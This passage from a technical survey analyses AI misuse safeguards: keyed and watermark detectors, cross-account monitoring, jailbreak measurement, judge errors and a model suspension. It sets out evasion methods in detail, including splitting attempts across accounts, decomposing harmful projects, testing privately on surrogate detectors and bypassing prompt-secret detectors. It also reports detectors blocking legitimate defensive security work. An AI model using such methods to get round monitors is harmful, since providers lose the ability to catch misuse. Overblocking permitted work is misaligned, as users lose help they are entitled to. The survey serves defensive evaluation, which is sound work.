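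The paper describes these as 20 monitored policies, but recognising which memorised person an answer concerns is probably easier than telling one category of harm from another. It reports that the detector caught about 80% of these disclosures at a false-positive rate given as 0.1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Establishing the lower rate would require about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false flags, but the paper describes a test set of only 2,000 samples.

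Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) show in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that if a provider watermarks each customer's outputs with a separate key, someone with access to the detector can trace text back to the customer, even when the watermark encodes no identity. They argue that rules should limit how closely providers tie keys to customers and who may query the detector.

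### If the attacker can query the detector

All the results for activation watermarking assume silent monitoring. If the detector blocked requests instead, each response would depend on the real key and so give an attacker information that no surrogate can provide.

The closest evidence comes from text watermarks, which mark text as machine-written. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) tested attackers who edit a text to remove its watermark and can check only whether the detector still finds it. They could use the result to decide when to stop editing, but not which words to change, so they damaged the text only slightly less than attackers who edited without checking.

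A verdict would probably be more useful to someone trying to misuse a model. They don't need to learn which part of a request triggered the detector, because they can send different complete requests and keep the ones that pass. When 68% of harmful answers pass, one or two attempts will usually be enough.

Verdicts can also help an attacker build a better surrogate. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that an attacker with modest resources could closely imitate a deployed safety filter by querying it, and suggested changing the filter's policies over time so that the imitation goes out of date. Changing the key should have a similar effect, but only if the provider changes it faster than an attacker can learn to imitate the detector.

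Silent monitoring avoids most of this, although the provider eventually has to act on what it finds. If it closes an account soon after a flag, the attacker learns something about which request triggered the flag. Waiting, or acting on several flags together, reveals less but leaves the attacker with access for longer.

### When the secret is in the prompt

An earlier keyed detector, *DataSentinel* (2025), shows that a secret can be impossible to guess and still offer little protection. It checks material for prompt injections before a model reads it by asking a separate language model to ignore the material and repeat a secret random string. Instructions that take over the separate model should stop it from repeating the string, so DataSentinel flags the material if the string is missing from the reply.

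The detector missed almost no attacks in the original paper's tests, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried. According to *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), the secret isn't truly hidden from an adaptive attacker, because the model that reads the attacker's text also has the secret in its prompt.

Activation watermarking avoids this weakness because its key never appears in any text. The provider computes the similarities outside the model, so an attacker cannot obtain them by prompting it.

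A secret key also doesn't exempt a text filter from the limit that Ball and colleagues proved for filters much faster than the model they guard, because their theorem covers every such filter, whatever its key.

### Keys that leak or can be estimated

Text watermarks have used secret keys for years, and attackers have found ways around them. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), which shares two authors with the activation watermarking paper, evaded the watermarks it tested at least 96.7% of the time, using no more than $10 of computing. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the secret key of one watermark from a few samples of marked text.

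Neither result applies directly to activation watermarking. An attacker can remove a text watermark by rewriting the text after receiving it, but this doesn't prevent detection by an activation watermark, because the provider reads the activations while the model is producing the answer. Users also don't see the activations, and the training discourages changes to the text that might reveal the key.

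The key would be much less safe if the watermarked model leaked. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a different keyed defence, which applies a secret transformation to a model so that jailbreaks developed on the public version work less well. When attackers guessed keys at random, the best of ten guesses gave an average success rate of 29.9% across three models. But the developers concede that someone with the protected model's parameters could probably approximate the key well. The same is probably true of activation watermarking, whose training deliberately makes the secret direction a strong sign of harmful output.

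### Fresh randomness

Several defences draw new random numbers for every request, so there is no long-term secret to steal. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes in detail, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the results. Its developers designed it to counter jailbreaks that add a string of odd-looking characters to a request. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in these strings cut the attack success rate to below 1%.

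Those strings were fixed in advance. An attacker who expects random changes can look for wording that survives most of them, and can test it privately because the random numbers come from a known distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed's adaptive tests worked this way, and the majority vote gave little protection against them.

SmoothLLM also has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that a limited number of character changes will break the attack and that the attacker can't see the random numbers. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes the second assumption explicit and relaxes the first by allowing a small probability that an attack survives the changes. Developers can estimate that probability from experiments.

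The voting part of the guarantee is simple. If all N copies give the same verdict, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true share of copies that would give it is

0.025^(1/N).

This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so it takes at least six unanimous copies to show that a majority would agree. But the calculation doesn't show whether the majority is right. As *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out, the guarantee doesn't apply if the attack isn't fragile in the assumed way, and the system is then only as safe as the model behind it. For example, a harmful request in ordinary prose can keep its meaning despite a few misspelled words.

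Other ways of adding randomness have had less testing. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) lists a 2023 defence that picks at random among several language models and reportedly cut attack success from 37.5% to 0%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a newer method that disrupts each prompt and then tries to repair it. Its developers report that it withstands both known and adaptive attacks.

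For activation watermarking, too, the published evidence comes from the team that designed it, and no independent test seems to have appeared. An outside team could start by repeating the four-key experiment with more keys and several thousand candidates, to find out whether any kind of prompt reliably evades detection under new keys.

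## Watching accounts and traffic over time

A detector that judges each exchange separately keeps no record of a user's earlier attempts. If someone sends 1,000 versions of a harmful request and the last one passes, the detector treats that one as harmless, even if it flagged another version a minute earlier.

Such a detector also misses harmful projects that a user has divided into harmless requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under false identities. They asked a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, and no single request revealed the deception.

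In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that defeated leading detectors by probing them repeatedly. The attack raised many flags in the process, so the institute recommends traffic-level (in its words, "batch-level") monitoring, which looks for patterns across many exchanges or accounts. Its researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned.

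### Counting flags on each account

The simplest kind of traffic-level monitoring counts how many of an account's exchanges the detector flags. Suppose it flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and 10% of attack attempts. If flags are independent, the chance that an account with n exchanges collects at least k flags is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where p is the chance of a flag on each exchange and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i exchanges out of n.

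Over 1,000 exchanges, a harmless account gets half a flag on average and reaches five flags about 0.02% of the time. The detector flags only one attack attempt in ten, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still gets about 100 flags. A provider that investigates every account that reaches five flags would almost certainly find this attacker.

The attacker can respond by spreading the same 1,000 attempts over 100 accounts, with ten attempts each. These still produce about 100 flags, but each account has only a 0.16% chance of reaching the limit of five. The provider could then lower the limit. The table compares the attacker's 100 accounts with a million harmless accounts that also have ten exchanges each.

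| Flags needed | Attacking accounts caught, of 100 | Harmless accounts caught, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | about 5,000 |
| 2 | 26 | about 11 |
| 3 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking every account that a one-flag rule catches would take about 840 hours. Checking those caught by a two-flag rule would take about six hours and still find 26 of the attacker's accounts, which is probably enough to reveal the attack. To be sure of staying below two flags, the attacker would have to open 1,000 accounts and make only one attempt from each.

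False positives don't fall evenly on all users, and these figures depend heavily on the assumption that they do. Suppose that 1% of harmless accounts belong to people such as security researchers, and that the detector flags 2% of their exchanges, while the average over all harmless accounts stays at 0.05%. Over 1,000 exchanges, each of these users would collect about 20 flags, so about 10,000 of a million harmless accounts would reach five flags, instead of about 170. A provider could set a higher limit for such users after verifying their identities, but anyone who stole one of their accounts would also get the higher limit.

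The provider also has to choose between counting flags and measuring the share of exchanges flagged. An attacker can lower the share by sending harmless requests between attempts, but this doesn't remove any flags from the count. But a count is unfair to heavy users. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an honest user reaches a fifth flag after 10,000 exchanges on average, so the count should cover a limited period.

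### Linking accounts

Providers can counter the use of many accounts by linking those that seem to belong to one person, such as accounts that share payment details or a network address. Partial linking can be enough. If a provider sorted the attacker's 100 accounts into ten groups of ten, each group would contain 100 attempts and have about a 98% chance of reaching five flags.

Mistaken links can also make a group of innocent users reach the limit. If 1,000 people at a university share a network address and each has ten harmless exchanges, together they collect five false flags on average and have a 56% chance of reaching the limit.

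Brown and colleagues note that an attacker who keeps changing accounts has to find new ways to pay or pass verification, and that the switching itself may look unusual. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to get with stronger identity checks, like those banks use. Honest users would have to identify themselves too, and the checks wouldn't stop someone who uses a stolen account with a long, innocent history.

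### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Counting flags works only if the detector flags some of the attacker's requests, and it may flag none if each request is harmless by itself.

To measure how much help an attacker could get this way, Brown and colleagues built a set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They kept only questions that Claude refused, that weak open models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models agreed about the answer. The attacker in their tests had a weak model on a private computer and access to a strong guarded model. The weak model did the planning and put the results together, while the guarded model received only harmless-looking questions. They define the attacker's gain, or "misuse uplift", as

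uplift = share correct with the guarded model's help − share correct with the weak model alone.

When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it refused nearly all of them, so it answered about 1% correctly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 19%, and dividing the questions raised it to 51%. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dividing the questions worked about as well as the best jailbreak (46% against 47%).

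The gain depends on how strong the attacker's own model is. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, answered 73% of the questions by itself and did no better with GPT-5's help. The answers counted as correct were those that strong models agreed on, so some may be wrong.

Llama Guard 3, classifying one prompt at a time, had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on divided requests. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

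Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of prompts. A judge can read only a limited amount of text, so if it reads a user's latest prompts, it can miss revealing ones that were followed by many harmless ones. They therefore gave the judge each user's 30 prompts that the fine-tuned detector had scored as most harmful, regardless of when they were sent. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because a model trained to classify single texts is poor at connecting several.

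Most flags were still wrong. When one prompt in 400 was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of cases, about 18% of the flags on users were correct. The paper calls the other 82% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong. For single prompts, 0.4% of flags were correct, although flags on users and flags on prompts aren't directly comparable. The test was hard because the harmless prompts also came from questions about sensitive biology.

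### Reading a conversation as it develops

A sequential monitor is a detector that rereads a conversation as it grows and rescores it at each step. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between users and AI agents. The main set included 582 conversations in which the user split a harmful goal into several requests, typically seven, and 583 similar but harmless conversations.

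As a monitor, Gemma 4 had an AUROC of 0.90 when it read one message at a time and 0.96 when it read the whole conversation. Reading the whole conversation also raised the share of harmful conversations it caught from 78% to 96%, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that caught 96% had a well-timed first flag in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best of the Gemma monitors reached 50%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag is usually better for a provider than a late one, but it gives a reviewer less evidence to act on.

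The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the guarded model refused. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors based on most of the models tested flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a refused attempt is useful evidence if the aim is to find people who keep probing, and a provider might reasonably add it to the account's count without interrupting the user.

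A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for checking every conversation. The transcripts were also fixed in advance, so the test was non-adaptive. Pramod and colleagues say a good score on it does not measure robustness to a deliberate adversary.

### Comparing requests from different accounts

A sequential monitor can't connect pieces that an attacker sends from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations, and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic found the campaign later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

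Brown and colleagues built a system that does this comparison while requests are still arriving. An ordinary detector first gives each request a suspicion score. Another model then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, eₜ, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system keeps earlier requests in clusters and finds the cluster whose centre, cⱼ, is most similar to the new request:

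j* = the j that gives the largest eₜ · cⱼ.

The system adds each request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if the nearest is too different. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts sent them. An LLM judge reads these alongside the new request if that request is suspicious enough on its own, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set limit. Because the system compares each request with cluster centres instead of every earlier request, it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

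The researchers tested the system with their own divided attack on cybersecurity exercises. A weaker model planned the work and gave narrow tasks to separate GPT-5.2 agents. The weaker model solved 37% to 40% of the exercises this way and none on its own. The researchers then hid these attacks among ten or a hundred times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests.

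| Harmless conversations per harmful one | System | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-conversation detector | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Comparison across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Single-conversation detector | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Comparison across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Comparing accounts helped at both levels, but only moderately, and the false-positive rates were high. A false-positive rate of 1.5% is about 30 times the 0.05% of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' detectors flag. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, which would further lower the share of flags that are correct.

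Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the system for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found that rewording could scatter the pieces of an attack across several clusters, so the developers made the system search a group of related clusters instead of one. Some red-teamers planted false approvals for the LLM judge to read, and the system caught 82% of those sessions. Because the developers used the red-teamers' findings to improve the system, these results don't show how well the final version would do against new attackers.

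The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't designed it to do. Attackers who changed accounts reused variations of the same jailbreak, and the system's clustering placed those variations near one another. Changing accounts therefore protects an attacker less than it would against a system that simply counts flags. An attacker can avoid this by developing a new jailbreak for each account, but that takes much more work.

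### How long to keep the data

A provider can compare this week's requests with last week's only if it stores them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention for all traffic, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this requirement also overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log any access by its staff.

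Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published that September, explains that sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it isn't enough. Many customers agreed but still couldn't use the model, especially in regulated industries, where rules may limit who can read legal or medical material.

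OpenAI used this objection to offer an alternative. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across related exchanges while the data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only an alert's category and severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule.

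Anthropic announced a similar arrangement the next month. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page that lists models up to November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default minimum for Fable 5 and its successors, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

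Sending flags to the customer makes sense if the attacker is a rogue employee or someone with stolen credentials. It would help little if the customer were the attacker, although large companies with negotiated contracts are among the less likely suspects. It could also make an attack that uses stolen accounts at several companies harder to notice, since each company's staff would review only their own part. In serious cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer after written notice, and says it may then store flagged content and have people review it.

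Thirty days is also short for a patient attacker, who can spread attempts over several months. A provider could keep a tally of flags after deleting the text, but reviewers could not then check whether the old flags were correct.

Keeping records longer and comparing more accounts expose more of what honest users write. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users. The judge in a system like that of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues may read a harmless user's request next to extracts from other users' conversations and refuse it partly because of what those users wrote. The provider would struggle to explain the refusal without revealing something about them. These harms are easier to justify for catching weapons misuse and serious cyberattacks than for catching minor policy breaches, and a provider could limit cross-account comparison to the first two.

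### Bans and retraining

When a provider bans accounts that are repeatedly flagged, an attacker has to keep replacing them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being flagged and the provider bans an account at its fifth flag, an account lasts 50 attempts on average. An automated attack that needs 500,000 attempts would then use up about 10,000 accounts, while a skilled person who needs only 100 attempts would use about two. Bans therefore do much more to stop automated attacks than careful manual ones.

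Banning an attacker doesn't repair the weakness they found, so developers take flagged exchanges that reviewers have confirmed as misuse, add variations of them to the training data and retrain the detector. They have to check that the new version doesn't flag many more harmless requests, as happened with the detector Anthropic retrained before it redeployed Fable 5. A provider that still has recent traffic can run the new detector on it to find out who used the same technique before the repair.

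Detectors miss some attacks, so providers also need outside reports. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and says it may change its detectors in response to feedback.

Retraining works best against a technique that is hard to replace. UK AISI warns that better detectors alone may not stop its automated attack, because the attack is a general method that can produce new jailbreaks after developers block the old ones. Retraining can still force an attacker to start again, which is expensive if each new search uses up thousands of accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack.

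### Attacks that leave no trace

All these methods need the attacker to leave evidence on the provider's service, and private testing on a surrogate detector leaves none. If such testing lowers the chance of a flag from 10% to 1% per exchange, and the attacker needs only ten exchanges, the provider has a 90% chance of receiving no flags. Linking accounts and keeping data for longer wouldn't help, because there would be nothing suspicious to link.

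Comparing the content of requests might still reveal the attack if several people use the same technique or one person uses it often enough to form a cluster. Against a single short attack, the provider's best protection is a private detector. It forces attackers to do more of their testing on the real service, where each failed attempt can add a flag to their account.

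## How evasion is measured and how severe it is

How much a private detector slows an attacker depends on how many failed attempts an attack takes, and the usual ways of measuring that can give conflicting results. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts against each of two systems. The first gives 20 harmful answers, all to variations of one narrow question. The second gives 5, but they come from a strategy that works on almost any question about the same kind of weapon. Most attackers would rather face the second system, even though the attack success rate is four times higher on the first.

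### Rates per attempt and per query

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but it means little without the number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds against each model. For chemical misuse, its November 2026 entries include 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success against the first model and a 95% chance against the second, so a fourfold difference would shrink to less than twofold. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

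A low success rate can also come from refusing too much. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They recommend scoring the request and the response separately, so that a harmless reply to an alarming request doesn't count as a serious finding. On 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%.

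The industry consortium MLCommons reports a difference instead of a rate:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers without an attack − share under attack.

The same evaluators score both sets of answers, so some of their errors cancel out. But a model that behaves badly from the start can have a small gap. A model whose rate of acceptable answers falls from 99% to 80% under attack has a gap of 19 points. One that falls from 70% to 60% has a gap of only 10 points, although it gives twice as many unacceptable answers under attack.

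Cunningham and colleagues measured vulnerabilities per query in their bounty programs. A similar measure, vulnerabilities per thousand queries, accounts for the attacker's effort but treats every query as equal effort. If a skilled red-teamer finds one vulnerability in 500 queries, the rate is 2 per thousand. If someone else then runs a script that sends 99,500 useless queries, the rate drops to 0.01 per thousand, even though the system is no harder to break.

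### Hours and dollars

Time is a better measure of the effort an attack takes. UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. The second took roughly forty times as long, but that is still only a day's work for an expert. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

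The hours needed to find a jailbreak depend heavily on who is searching, and they measure only the first discovery. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next person needs only minutes to use it. An automated attack may take little human time but many queries, so it can look easy when effort is measured in hours but hard when it is measured in queries.

Searches that find nothing also carry information. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, one every m hours on average, the chance of finding none in T hours is

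e^(−T/m).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5's safeguards without finding one. If the total was 3,000 hours, an average of less than about 1,000 hours to find one would be hard to reconcile with this result, because the chance of finding none would be under 5%. This estimate applies only to people who work like those testers, and someone with a new idea might find one in an afternoon.

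FAR.AI, the organisation behind the layer-by-layer attack described earlier, measures cost in dollars. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques to run 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It assembled 1,000 of these attacks at random and 500 with expert guidance. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

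| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 almost certainly does not include the work of collecting the techniques and building software to combine them. Still, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some of the successful attacks used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be an artifact of the method.

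The zeros are less informative. They imply that fewer than about 0.2% of attacks assembled this way would be universal, but they don't measure attacks that use other techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI's search found none.

The number of universal strategies found also depends on the definition. A strategy that gets answers to seven of eight questions is universal by FAR.AI's rule, but would not have counted in Anthropic's bounty program, which required all eight. A count of zero is therefore easier to achieve under Anthropic's rule.

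### How much the answer helps

A jailbreak counted in Anthropic's bounty programs only if its answer contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. This standard becomes more lenient towards the provider as models improve. Suppose a model without safeguards scores 20 points on a question and a jailbroken answer scores 12. The jailbreak counts because it recovers 60% of the points. If the next model would score 60 without safeguards and the same jailbreak scores 25, it no longer counts, although the attacker gets twice as much information as before.

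Detailed answers are also not always useful. An answer that gets nine of ten steps right scores 90%, but the procedure may fail without the tenth. An expert could perhaps supply the missing step but a novice could not, so the usefulness of an answer with a given score can depend on the attacker.

### Checking the judges

Most of these measures require someone to decide which answers are harmful. When there are thousands of answers, evaluators usually use a language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 paper from the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila, compared such judges with people.

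The researchers took 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used five methods on four open models. One method repeated the plain request, and the other four were published jailbreak attacks. A fine-tuned judge called StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers for the rest. In a check of 90 outside assignments, the labels matched on harmful or harmless 95% of the time.

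People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of the successes StrongREJECT reported were false. The exact share depends on the mix of attacks, because some produce far more answers than others. The paper gives 1,437 as 78% of the answers, but it also says that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises, which fits only the lower figure.

The researchers then tested four other fine-tuned judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, on 2,746 of the answers. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, so moving its threshold would have helped little. Combining judges didn't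 solve the problem either, because on some requests almost all the judges were wrong.

The paper's title is too strong if it refers to judging in general. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the study as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the four judges were not tested on the plain refusals that most failed attacks produce. They would presumably classify those correctly. But reported successes come from the answers that a judge flags, so the result casts doubt on any count of flagged answers that hasn't been checked.

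### How a judge's errors inflate or hide evasion

Write s for the true success rate of an attack, and TPR and FPR for the judge's own true-positive and false-positive rates. Then

reported success rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

The table shows the result for a judge that recognises 80% of harmful answers and mislabels 10% of harmless ones.

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
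| 1% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 52% |

This judge makes a strong safeguard look much weaker than it is and a weak one look slightly stronger. A system that stops 99% of attacks and one that stops 95% score less than three points apart, so an evaluator could easily mistake the difference for noise.

Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. Many studies count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of N answers, and if none of them is harmful, this still happens with probability

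1 − (1 − FPR)ᴺ.

Best-of-N, one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. A judge that mislabels 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful would report a success on practically every request, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. The risk of false successes is greater if an attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search, because it can learn to produce answers that the judge mislabels.

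The study's correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the 5% example above, 4 of the 13.5 points are real, so the precision is about 30% and the correction gives 4%. This is one point too low because the judge cleared some harmful answers. The study can't estimate how common these are, because nobody labelled any answers that StrongREJECT had cleared.

The harmful answers that a judge misses could outnumber the confirmed ones. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 answers as harmful and people confirm 44. If only 1% of the other 9,800 are harmful, the judge missed 98. The researchers understandably left these misses out because labelling thousands of refusals is expensive, but an evaluator who wants to claim that a system is robust has to label at least a random sample of the unflagged answers.

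In tests of detectors, a judge's errors directly affect the measured evasion rate. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the detector misses 20, so the true evasion rate is 20%. If the judge labels as harmful 72 of the 80 answers the detector catches but only 8 of the 20 it misses, the measured rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. This can easily happen when the judge and the detector are similar models that miss the same kinds of harmful answers. A judge can also make the rate too high. If it labels all 100 harmful answers correctly but also labels 20 harmless answers as harmful, and the detector correctly lets those 20 through, the measured rate is 40 out of 120, or 33%.

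*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting the request as broken. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The judges still misclassify three in ten of these answers on average, and keeping the easy cases moves attention away from harms that are hard to recognise.

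Even the human labels measure compliance rather than danger, because labellers marked an answer harmful if it was an attempt to help, whether or not the instructions would work.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a widely used model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement about one bypass. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. They exploited the fact that looking for a flaw to fix involves much the same work as looking for one to attack.

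The government learned of Amazon's report, and on the evening of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

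Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The directive cited national security authorities, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one.

Officials had reasonable grounds for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. Officials who learned of a bypass three days after launch could not yet know its extent. AI Frontiers also argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are dangerous. The choice of export controls is harder to explain, because they restrict who may receive a technology, and an American attacker could have used the bypass just as well as a foreign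 one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of such controls.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. The vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release one.

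These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report did little to help attackers. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the target was easy and the tests don't show what Fable 5 would have found in more difficult code. Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is also in tension with a list it published after the redeployment, which includes exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5's detectors to block.

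The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new detector. Anthropic says the detector blocks over 99% of cases of "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", but doesn't say how many cases it tested and gives no figure for adapted versions. The company trained the detector to recognise the behaviour in the report, so it probably blocks some variants too, but the published figure doesn't show this.

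The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's view that the original safeguards were good, but it doesn't show how much the new detector improved them.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more coding and debugging requests the new detector wrongly flags and sends to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These false positives came on top of a safety margin that was already much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. It also blocks some plainly defensive tasks that it never meant to stop. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that security professionals complained that the detectors kept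 them from legitimate defensive work and research. Without a false-positive rate for such users, nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra protection was worth it.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

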